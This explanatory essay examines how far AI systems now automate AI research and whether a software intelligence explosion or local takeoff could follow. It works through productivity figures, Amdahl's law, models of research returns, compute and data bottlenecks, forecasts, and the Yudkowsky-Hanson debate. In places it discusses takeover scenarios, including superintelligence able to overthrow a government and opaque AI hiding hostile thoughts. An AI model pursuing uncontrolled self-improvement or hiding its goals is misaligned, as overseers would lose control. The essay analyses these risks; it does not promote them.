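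The public relies largely on what companies choose to release about how much of their AI development is done by AI. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes these releases as patchy and voluntary, and concludes that the existing evidence is not enough to forecast where automated AI research is heading.

### Why doesn't 45 times the code mean 45 times the research?

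Anthropic's statements imply a large gap between how much more its researchers produce with AI and how much faster its research moves. In March 2026 it asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In August it said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

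A rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law explains how all these figures could be roughly right. If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the total gain:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on the part AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The shares below are only illustrations, since no laboratory has published the real figure.

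| Share of time sped up | That part 8 times faster | That part 45 times faster | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 8.3 | 10 |

If writing code once took half of a laboratory's time, making it 45 times faster would not quite double the overall pace. Raising the speedup from 8 to 45 times would make little difference. The first column matters more, and progress on the tasks that people still do could have a much bigger effect than more code.

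Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than engineers can review it. This is one reason the company also has Claude review code. Employees also have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. Chip time limits experiments too. An agent can write the code for a training run in minutes, but that doesn't shorten the time the run needs on the chips.

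In March 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a broader argument from such limits in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. Lambert accepted that models were already helping to improve models, but expected friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's loss on a test set, but leading researchers have to make many changes work together without damaging the model elsewhere. Lambert remembered similar excitement about "AutoML", software that searched for better network designs, which had never changed the researcher's job.

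Adding agents brings diminishing returns, too. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and somebody has to direct the agents. Lambert thought many researchers could use three or four agents at once, and some could use 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. However good the agents get, managers will still argue over who gets the compute, and a company is unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of it to agents running experiments entirely by themselves.

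OpenAI's later figures, including $7,000 a day, suggest that some researchers may be able to keep a great many agents busy. But agents can direct other agents, so the limit may depend less on how many tasks a person can think of than on how well the models choose tasks for themselves. Anthropic has some mixed evidence on how well they do this.

Claude does extremely well when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these results don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

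In a more open-ended project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

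Anthropic also tested models' judgement. It picked 129 real research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude judge that knew how each session had ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, where the human's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher would therefore benefit from using such a model for a second opinion, but not from always following its suggestions.

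Anthropic argues that better judgement may not be essential, because ideas like the transformer come years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This fits the history of deep learning, which has advanced mostly through a few inventions and a lot of compute. It also suggests that compute could limit progress. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, raised this objection, pointing to bottlenecks in both data and compute.

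Other critics objected more to the tone. Arun Rao of UCLA expected self-improvement to take longer than Anthropic did, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage was also less convinced that it was close. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw some marketing in Anthropic's account, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Anthropic does have a commercial interest in showing that Claude can do its engineers' work. But its admission that research had not doubled in speed goes against that interest, which makes the admission more believable.

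### Where does this fall on the 2002 scale?

*Levels of Organization* contains a scale for exactly this question. Besides the stages of self-improvement, Yudkowsky described four stages in how programmers and an AI might share the work of improving the AI:

1. The AI is no more help than an ordinary optimizing compiler.
2. The AI understands and improves a handful of its components, but too few to speed up the project noticeably.
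3. The AI has taken over a significant part of the work, and its programming skill may be critical to keeping the system running. Development is still "strongly" programmer-dominated, because progress depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity.
4. Development is "weakly" programmer-dominated. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time for it.

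Next would come a stage in which the AI contributes about as much as the programmers, and then one in which it contributes more.

Overall, the leading laboratories seem to be late in the third stage. They are past the second, since Anthropic says AI has made its research significantly faster. Agents do a large part of the work, while people choose the problems and decide which results to trust. The fourth stage has begun in places. Claude's agents designed their own experiments on weak supervision, and models sometimes suggest a better next step in an investigation than a researcher does. On narrow tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up training code, AI has gone beyond the end of Yudkowsky's list.

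The scale fits badly partly because Yudkowsky expected progress to depend on the overall balance between programmers and AI, and that balance now varies enormously from task to task. An average across tasks isn't very meaningful when AI is superhuman at optimization but mediocre at directing research.

He also thought the programmers might stay ahead of the AI because there were many of them or because the AI was slow. At OpenAI, the agents now work three times as many hours as the people do, and people instead stay ahead through their judgement and their authority over the compute.

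The scale divides all improvement between the programmers and the AI, and leaves out compute. A laboratory that trains the same design on ten times as many chips gets a better model without much creativity from the programmers or the AI.

Yudkowsky was more accurate about how an AI might begin to overtake its programmers. He argued that it could do so before it matched people's general abilities. Compilers had already taken over most low-level optimization because they were fast and had an "immunity to boredom", and he expected a more advanced AI to apply the same advantages to higher levels of design. Claude's 800 fixes are a good example, because an engineer could have made any one of them but not all 800 in a month.

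## Could AI-driven research run away without more hardware?

Leading laboratories get more chips every year, so the recent speedup in their work doesn't show what AI could do with the chips they already have. If better software alone could keep speeding up the research that produces it, progress wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories, and AI might advance enormously before anyone outside these laboratories could react.

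Eth and Davidson (2025) call this possibility a "software intelligence explosion" in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organization Forethought. Like Yudkowsky in 1998 and 2008, they ask whether each gain is enough to produce the next, but they apply the question to AI systems that do research and build their successors. Their argument also depends on a number that one can try to estimate from past research.

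### Doublings that speed up or slow down

Suppose AI does all the research and the chips never change. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers.

Improvements get harder to find, so the second doubling takes more papers than the first. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months. If the third then takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in six weeks. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

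The general version of the model has two equations:

A = Rʳ

dR/dt = c·A

- A is the level of the software, measured by how much research the AI can do on the fixed set of chips.
- R is all the research done so far.
- r is the returns to research, the number of times A doubles when R doubles.
- c is a constant that sets the pace at the start.

The time each doubling takes follows from these equations:

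1. To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. The AI does research twice as fast during each doubling as during the one before.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

When r is 1.2, this factor is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. If the first takes 6 months, the second takes 5.3 and the third 4.8. In the model, infinitely many doublings take a total of 6/(1 − 0.89), or about 55 months. When r is 0.8, the factor is about 1.19, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, though the software still improves without limit.

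| r | Second doubling, if the first takes 6 months | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 years | 82 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 3.0 | 3.8 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

No real process could follow the 1.2 curve to its end. About two weeks before the end, the software would be a trillion times as efficient as at the start and would double its efficiency again in less than two days. Eth and Davidson point out that signals take time to cross a chip, and that a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. As software approached such limits, r would have to fall. Training time would probably slow progress much earlier, since a new model can take months to train, although better algorithms could shorten that too.

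The model is useful for the early part of the curve, and an r above 1 means that research speeds up for a while. Nobody knows how long that would last. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should be only slightly above the level of the first AI that can do all the research.

Software could still improve quickly if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose, for illustration, that full automation cuts the first doubling to one month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five doublings make the software about 30 times better in 300 days. They think this is roughly as fast as leading AI systems were improving in 2025 from software, hardware and spending combined, and AI would already be extremely capable when it happened.

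### Estimating r

Under this model, software's percentage growth rate is r times that of cumulative research, so researchers can estimate r by dividing the first rate by the second. For example, Eth and Davidson report that algorithms for large problems typically became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computing graduates grew by around 7%. That gives an r of about 4, though they warn against putting much weight on it.

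They also collected estimates by Epoch AI for several narrower fields. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) later added a new estimate and compared it with others, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision, by Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Tadepalli |
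| Language models, by Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Eth and Davidson |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 | not given | Eth and Davidson |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was between 1 and 4. They reasoned that most of these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run, each of which might double r. Those adjustments are informed guesses, and without them several of the estimates are close to 1.

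When the value is only slightly above 1, the model predicts slow acceleration. With Tadepalli's 1.07, each doubling takes only about 4% less time than the one before. If the first took six months, the model would take more than 11 years to reach its limit, and the chips would certainly change in that time.

The data are also poor. The figures for computer vision rely on counts of people publishing papers in the field, but ideas move between fields. For instance, language models use residual connections, a technique from computer vision, and a count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed it. Counting only a company's staff leaves out academic research. If research outside the companies grew more slowly than research inside them, estimates of r that exclude it would be too low.

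Estimates of software progress vary even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures from 1.5 times a year, for the first stage of training on a small scale, to ten times a year, for all software improvements together. Tadepalli assumes that research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. On that assumption, the lowest figure gives an r of about 0.5 and the highest about 2.7, so the choice of figure alone can determine whether the model predicts a runaway.

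Even with perfect data, the model might not apply. It describes a world in which the number of researchers grows fairly steadily, but people now use it to predict what would happen if millions of AI researchers appeared within months. The equations set no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so they imply that enough researchers could finish any amount of research in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

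Forethought published a second report in 2025, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, on how large an explosion might be. They used a central r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, objected that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. That is a fair warning about all these estimates, though an explicit model at least lets readers see which guesses matter.

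#### More researchers or better ones?

The simple model treats a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger group of less capable ones. Tadepalli notes the absurd implication that enough first-year computing students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

In Tadepalli's model, AI can improve by using less computing power on tasks it can already do, or by learning to do more tasks. A runaway requires both to happen fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still have to do end up limiting the pace of research. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to handle more and more work.

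Tadepalli used METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can do to estimate how fast automation would spread to new tasks. Each doubling of that length would automate about 60% of the research work that still needs people. In simulations using many combinations of plausible values, automation spread fast enough 85% of the time, but running costs fell fast enough only 56% of the time, and both happened in 49% of cases.

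Tadepalli says explicitly that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover widely varying published estimates. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of that compute would stop a runaway.

#### How strong is the loop now?

The r model assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead tried to measure the feedback loop while people still do some of the research. They took r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They then used Epoch AI's index of model ability to work out how much a better model has to help with research.

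Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on that index by about 4.5 points. When r is 1, the improved model must in turn double research effort to keep the process accelerating, or increase it by roughly 15% for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used the survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than the model Anthropic had when it launched Claude Code in February 2025. Even if the staff were right, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to only 9% per point, compounded.

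This suggests that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over that period as a whole. But a recent rise may not show up in an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. OpenAI, for example, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

If an AI company had a million times as much labour but no more compute, most of its new researchers might spend their time waiting for chips to test their ideas on.

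Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for research output, F, with compute K and labour L given equal weight, is:

F = (½Kˢ + ½Lˢ)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, s is −1 and the formula becomes:

F = 2/(1/K + 1/L)

If K and L both start at 1, output is also 1. As labour grows without limit, 1/L shrinks to zero and output approaches 2. Unlimited AI labour therefore only doubles the pace of research, just as Amdahl's law predicts when half of a job becomes instant. A higher σ gives very different results:

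| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | about 250,000 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that if σ is above 1, a runaway still depends on whether r is above 1. If σ is below 1, a runaway can happen only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of human researchers. They find that fairly implausible.

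If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If that share applies to research generally, r would have to be above 3, higher than most of the estimates in the earlier table.

#### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Suppose the relative price of compute halves. If a company then uses four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5. They had 27 observations, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

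Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and labour looked easy to substitute for each other. But they had assumed that a unit of compute is equally useful whatever the size of a company's best model. A company that wants to improve a huge model may need huge experiments. When they instead counted how many experiments of nearly that size a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional labour is useless without more experiments.

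The same data imply either that a runaway is possible or that compute would almost certainly prevent it, depending on what researchers count as an input, and the data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that it could badly distort the second estimate. It also conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that the final training of released models took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

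#### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them over time. This works if experiments can stay informative without getting larger. But companies also use efficiency gains to train more capable models. Whitfill and Wu point out that if useful experiments have to scale up with those models, the gains don't increase the number of experiments a company can run.

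Researchers could also test ideas on small models and predict how they will work on large ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this is a one-time gain that raises the limit without removing it. To avoid the bottleneck indefinitely, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

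Small experiments have a mixed record of predicting results at larger scale. Marin used them to forecast its largest training run accurately, but the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so a small test would have understated it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because researchers expected more compute each year and so had little reason to look for methods that work best in small runs. AIs doing research on a fixed set of chips would have a strong reason to look for them.

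More labour could also help by picking better experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train quickly. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People cost more at first, at around $2,500 for each 1% speedup, but their returns diminished much more slowly. A company with only these agents would gain little by running a million more of them, though better agents might find improvements that these missed.

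Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely. AI might rapidly improve the parts of training that are easy to test, until the parts it can't improve account for most of the cost. Research would speed up and then slow down again, even if r had been above 1 during the spurt.

### Could data run short?

Better training data has produced much of the progress that people attribute to software, and human experts created or checked a lot of that data. AI systems that took over the research would have to find a replacement for the experts' work.

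In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in Transformer, Davidson argues that AI research could overcome a shortage of data. Programs already check models' answers in mathematics and programming, so a model can write its own problems and learn from the answers that pass. Models also practise in simulated environments that reward them for success. Davidson expects AI researchers to find methods that learn from far less data, because people can learn this way. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while the driverless-car company Waymo needed vastly more data.

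Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the data AI would need to learn AI research doesn't yet exist. Much of what good researchers know is in their heads, including how to choose a promising project or run an enormous computing cluster. Reed imagines every worker at the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining each step. In his scenario, collecting the first batch of recordings would take months, the first attempt to use it would fail, and the delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

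Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds training environments for AI laboratories, describes a similar shortage today. To train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, the company needs experts in such attacks, and there are few of them. McIntyre says rushing the work will "just produce slop".

Reed's objection is strongest for skills that people can judge only after months or years, and weaker for improving an algorithm, where a test can show within hours whether a change worked. AI could therefore get much better at optimizing training code while improving slowly at choosing research directions or doing most other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The acceleration might spread to other skills if the system discovered a much more efficient way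 to learn.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The best-known person to change his mind in late 2026 was the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Transformer had quoted him among the sceptics, predicting that models would need "mind-stretching amounts" of examples from human experts in every field. In early 2026, he would probably still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

On 13 November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gave a much shorter timeline. Patel now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then produce so much progress in one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Patel's main reasons were AI's rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and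 evidence that AI was already speeding up work at the leading laboratories.

Those reasons support the first part of the forecast better than the second. A program can score the results of much AI research, as it can in mathematics, but many other jobs don't have results that a program can score. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintained that models were less productive because they lacked basic learning abilities, and rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. The forecast therefore depends on automated researchers fixing that weakness quickly.

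Ege Erdil, who had worked on some of the early estimates of r, expected a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. The two agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that even a 20% chance justified serious planning.

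Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, was more worried about the immediate future. According to Patel's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows development.

None of these forecasts requires progress to run away on a fixed set of chips. Companies will keep buying hardware, and more capable AI can earn them the money to buy more. Patel could be right about 2030 even if r is below 1. A shortage of chips or data could delay the process by years without preventing it.

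Erdil and Kokotajlo also made predictions that people can check fairly soon. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expected that by then AI could beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

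## Who claims to have been right, and on what grounds?

It is too early to check Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts, but Yudkowsky and Hanson have had years to compare theirs with events. In late 2021 Yudkowsky said that he had come off better than Hanson in their debate. Hanson wrote the next year that the latest AI systems gave little support to the idea of a sudden takeoff. A prediction-by-prediction comparison, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), put Hanson slightly ahead. The three assessments mostly agree about what has happened since 2008, but not about what the two men predicted or whether the most important predictions can be judged yet.

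### What Yudkowsky took back

Yudkowsky gave up his early designs well before deep learning succeeded. On his website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", including *Levels of Organization*. He no longer thinks that paper's theory is useful for building an AI from scratch, though he still considers it a decent hypothesis about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. In his note on the paper, he writes that the book containing it should come out in late 2006, so he had apparently reached this verdict about six years before AlexNet.

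At that point he still wanted to build seed AI but was replacing one design with another. In a 2005 essay for would-be recruits, he wrote that the institute planned to use a successor to the 2002 theory, which might let a few brilliant people do the job. A year later, the institute was still asking for money on its website to build a self-improving AI.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky's explanations of his early mistakes were mainly about why he took so long to see AI as dangerous, and much less about why he had been so confident in his forecasts and technical ideas.

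### The guess of 2005 to 2020

Critics most often quote Yudkowsky's 2001 guess that the Singularity would arrive between 2005 and 2020, depending on funding. He explained elsewhere that his real guess was about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened the range until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it, but it had not arrived by the end of 2020.

He also had a target date, which people sometimes mistake for his forecast. In *Staring Into the Singularity* (2001), he said he would like the Singularity to happen in 2005 and would have a reasonable chance of achieving this if someone gave him $100 million a year. The technology writer Kevin Kelly later listed 2005 as a prediction.

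The range was not unusual for its time. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He kept to those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

A mailing-list message from January 2001 shows that money wasn't the main problem with Yudkowsky's forecast, although a defender could say that nobody tested it under its own conditions, since he never got his hundred million a year. In the message, he explained that he had brought his date forward because he thought he had worked out how to build a seed AI on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. His estimate of the computing power needed to match a human had also fallen by three or four orders of magnitude, because he thought the brain used most of its parallel capacity to make up for the slowness of its cells, which manage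 around 200 steps a second.

His earlier estimate had been 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the new one was 10¹³ or 10¹⁴. Even at the higher rate, a computer would need about 95,000 years to do the 3 × 10²⁶ operations used to train a leading model in 2026. This comparison is a little unfair, because he was estimating what it takes to run a mind, not to train one. But his plan didn't include training on nearly that scale, and he would not have learned that he needed it by spending more on engineers.

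#### How much should a miss like this count?

Garfinkel cited this forecast and Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 to argue that people should not give extra weight to Yudkowsky's current estimates of AI risk. He acknowledged that he had picked bad predictions and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He defended using old examples, saying that only old forecasts have clear results.

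Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky, thought this was the wrong way to judge him. Ngo argued that someone who opens up a new subject will make some bad predictions, while people who never say anything bold avoid such mistakes. On this view, Yudkowsky's record is a reason to take his ideas seriously but discount his confidence. Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily assign unusually reliable probabilities, and that by 2022 the open question was whether the risk was closer to 5% or 99%.

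Both points seem right. Garfinkel later partly retreated, saying he should have either defended the post's general claim about deference more explicitly or dropped it.

### Three days of Go

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 without studying any human games, became the best-known piece of evidence in the dispute. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Hanson had stressed the value of accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, thought the result counted against Hanson because the program played better without centuries of human Go theory.

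Hanson had also expected AI projects to depend on specialized parts from many suppliers, but one laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero around a single, fairly simple network. Go programs had taken only about two years to advance from never threatening a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast, because it was more extreme than even he had expected.

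Training the program took more hardware than he implied. He wrote that the program used four TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips, but it used those for playing, not training. DeepMind's paper on the program reports 4.9 million practice games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, playing them one after another would take about 12 years, so finishing in three days required the equivalent of roughly 1,500 machines.

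Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was a very small piece of evidence, because his view had always allowed for narrow tools that improve quickly without much accumulated knowledge. He wanted to estimate how complex a general AI must be by looking at the whole range of strong, broad systems, and he thought one program that relied on one simple method was little help with that. In *How Different AGI Software*, another response to Yudkowsky about Go, he accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a large advance. But he thought such advances were rare and that most of the value of innovation came from many small ones.

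Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. He agreed that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He suggested that Hanson's side write down its remaining assumption, that AI can't quickly absorb what people have learned about the wider world, and watch for evidence against it.

Language models came close to some of what Yudkowsky had in mind. A single network with a fairly simple design could absorb a large share of human writing within months and handle a huge range of subjects. However, these models needed that writing, and according to the 2023 comparison, a report on one Google model credited more people with work on data (18) than with work on its architecture. Reasoning models now learn more from their own attempts, as AlphaGo Zero did, but they still start from a network trained on human text. So far, general AI has not been able to do without human knowledge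 the way a Go program could.

### Was self-rewriting the point?

In his 2017 post, Yudkowsky said that most of his case for a takeoff had been about self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero persuaded him that something like a takeoff could happen without it.

By 2021 he had gone further. He said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a general system needed, and by how quickly such systems improved with more compute. He could now imagine AI reaching human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement or the other "old tricks" he had once thought necessary. He therefore found it more plausible that AI would spend some time at that level before any takeoff began. This was a substantial change from 2002, when he had argued that a long stay near the human level was unlikely.

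He can reasonably say that he was right, and even too cautious, if his main claim in the debate was that AI would improve faster than Hanson expected and with simpler designs. But the record up to 2021 is against him if he meant that AI would improve quickly because it rewrote itself.

Yudkowsky's early writing fits the second reading better. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he called an extremely rapid takeoff the most likely scenario. His default was a single AI, designed for self-improvement, that became superintelligent through "the dynamics of recursive self-enhancement". He expected rapid progress because he expected AI to improve itself, so rapid progress from another source does little to confirm his reasoning.

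#### The same danger from a different kind of AI

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, fully accept that modern AI comes from deep learning. They describe it as grown, not crafted, because engineers run the process that adjusts the weights but don't understand the result. They argue that this process will give a superintelligence preferences its makers didn't intend, and that everyone will die if anyone builds one with anything like present methods.

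Yudkowsky's hopes for safety had depended on designers who understood the AI's goals, so he had a reason to be more worried when it turned out that nobody understood the networks, though a critic might say he kept his conclusion after losing the argument for it. In 2001 he had advised designers to plan for several unfavourable possibilities, including an opaque AI that could hide hostile thoughts if it tried. AI systems are now normally opaque, though researchers can read some of what happens inside a network.

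Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, made a more general objection in March 2023, in a response to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had compared the problem to building a first rocket, where a mistake is very unlikely to make the rocket fly further on less fuel. Pope answered that people who find out that one of their arguments for a conclusion is wrong should, on average, become less confident in the conclusion.

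Pope also rejected the comparison between training and evolution, which produced people who don't care much about spreading their genes. Evolution shaped the brain's learning machinery and basic drives, and people learned their values during their lives. Training acts directly on what a network does, so Pope thought evolution was poor evidence about how networks would turn out.

Pope's general rule is sound, but it doesn't determine whether a particular mistake should make someone more or less optimistic about safety. AI was expected to be readable and turned out not to be, which is bad news for a safety plan that relied on reading it. Ordinary training worked surprisingly well, which is better news because the same methods also taught models to follow instructions. Yudkowsky gives much more weight to the first fact, and Pope to the second.

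### Do many similar companies rule out a local takeoff?

The 2023 comparison covered predictions from 2008 to 2013 for which its author thought strong evidence had come in:

| Question | Closer to the truth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense, a promising approach? | Yudkowsky | Language models surpassed it without using its contents |
| Would AI arrive before emulations, or computer copies of scanned brains? | Yudkowsky | AI advanced quickly, and emulations stayed distant |
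| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson | Developers routinely reuse one network's learning in another |
| Would one project's improvements help others? | Hanson | Almost everyone uses transformers |
| Would algorithms matter much more than compute? | Hanson | Progress depended on huge growth in compute |
| Could AI do without most human knowledge? | Unclear | Go programs could, but language models could not |
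| Would simple designs work across many subjects? | Unclear | They do, but Yudkowsky may not have clearly predicted it |

Yudkowsky later said he had made the last prediction when he pointed out to Hanson that people can design cars without a part of the brain specialized for it. The comparison's author searched the collected debate for this argument and couldn't find it. Readers also disputed the author's interpretation of Hanson. One suggested that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than forecasting if people still argue about whether it came true after its time has passed.

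Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong to expect that modest hardware would be enough. One of his reasons was that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel replied that this may show that a fairly short program could produce a mind, but that the program might still need an enormous amount of computing power. Deep learning works this way, since its training code is short but its training runs use vast amounts of computing power.

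The author also thought progress had come from many small refinements, as Hanson expected, rather than from a handful of deep insights. Later evidence is more favorable to Yudkowsky on this point. Most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for came from two changes. But those changes helped so much because compute kept growing, which again fits Hanson's view better.

Hanson's best point is about how improvements spread. Rival projects' designs converged, and several companies now have models of similar ability, whereas Yudkowsky had expected the designs to be too different for the projects to share discoveries easily.

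This removes one of his reasons for expecting a local takeoff, but it doesn't rule one out. If one company is six months ahead of its closest rival and AI ability doubles every six months, its lead is a factor of two. If automated research later cuts the doubling time to one month and the rival is still six months behind, the lead becomes a factor of 64. The rival might use the same automation to catch up before then. Rough equality among companies today is therefore only modest evidence about what would happen once AI did most of the research.

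Hanson still expects the whole economy to speed up together, without one AI outpacing it. In a later summary of his position, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects this transition to happen some time in the next few centuries and to take about a decade.

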